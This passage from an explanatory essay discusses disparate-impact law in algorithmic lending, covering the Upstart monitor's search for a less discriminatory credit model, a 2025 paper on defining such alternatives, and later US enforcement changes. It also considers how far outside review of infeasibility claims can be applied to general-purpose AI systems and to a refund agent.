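Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas study this problem more generally in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). One difficulty they identify is that once a lender knows who repaid, anyone can write a rule that would have approved more of the Black applicants who repaid and rejected more of the people who did not, but that rule may be useless for next year's applicants. They conclude that a purely numerical definition is not enough, and that the law also needs some standard of what is reasonable.

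They also show that finding the fairest model at a given level of accuracy can be computationally intractable in the worst case. In practice, they find that the limits are weak and that fairly simple methods can find good alternatives, so the worst-case result is a poor excuse for a lender not to search. For infeasibility claims, this supports requiring a reasonable search rather than an exhaustive one.

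### Enforcement since the case

Hayes wanted banking regulators to give guidance on how much accuracy a lender may insist on. The federal government has since moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, and in November the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law covering loans like Upstart's.

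Disparate-impact claims can still be brought under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognized them in 2015 and an executive order cannot overturn that ruling. States can also act, as Massachusetts did in July 2025 when it reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, partly over the effects of its AI underwriting model on Black and Hispanic applicants. But a settlement does not create a general rule about how accurate an alternative model must be, so the question that divided Upstart and the monitor is still open.

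### How far the case applies to AI developers

The monitor's work is the best evidence in this area that outsiders can seriously challenge an infeasibility claim. A small team with varied skills and good access, but without the full source code, found a plausible alternative that the company had not offered. The team could not make Upstart use that alternative, because its only real leverage was the threat of a lawsuit whose outcome neither side could predict. If a regulator had set the acceptable loss in advance, the same test results could have led to a decision.

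But a credit model is much easier to replace than most AI systems. It does one job, and Upstart already had a numerical measure of success and years of repayment records. The monitor could train many versions at modest cost and score 100,000 past applicants without lending anyone money. The monitor called a fully automated credit model "relatively easy to validate". A general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, many with no agreed measure of success, and retraining a frontier model to remove a dangerous ability could cost millions of dollars per attempt.

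Model 2 was also similar to the model it would have replaced, but with fewer variables and different settings. The smaller refund system would need a different model, new tools and perhaps changes to how the retailer's staff work, so a reviewer could go wrong in more ways when building it.

The refund agent is still closer to Upstart's model than to a general-purpose one, because it has a single task and a record of past decisions. In one respect it is even easier to test than Upstart's model, because a refund specialist can review a claim the agent rejected and judge whether the customer should have had the money. Upstart never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so neither its model nor the monitor's could learn from those cases.
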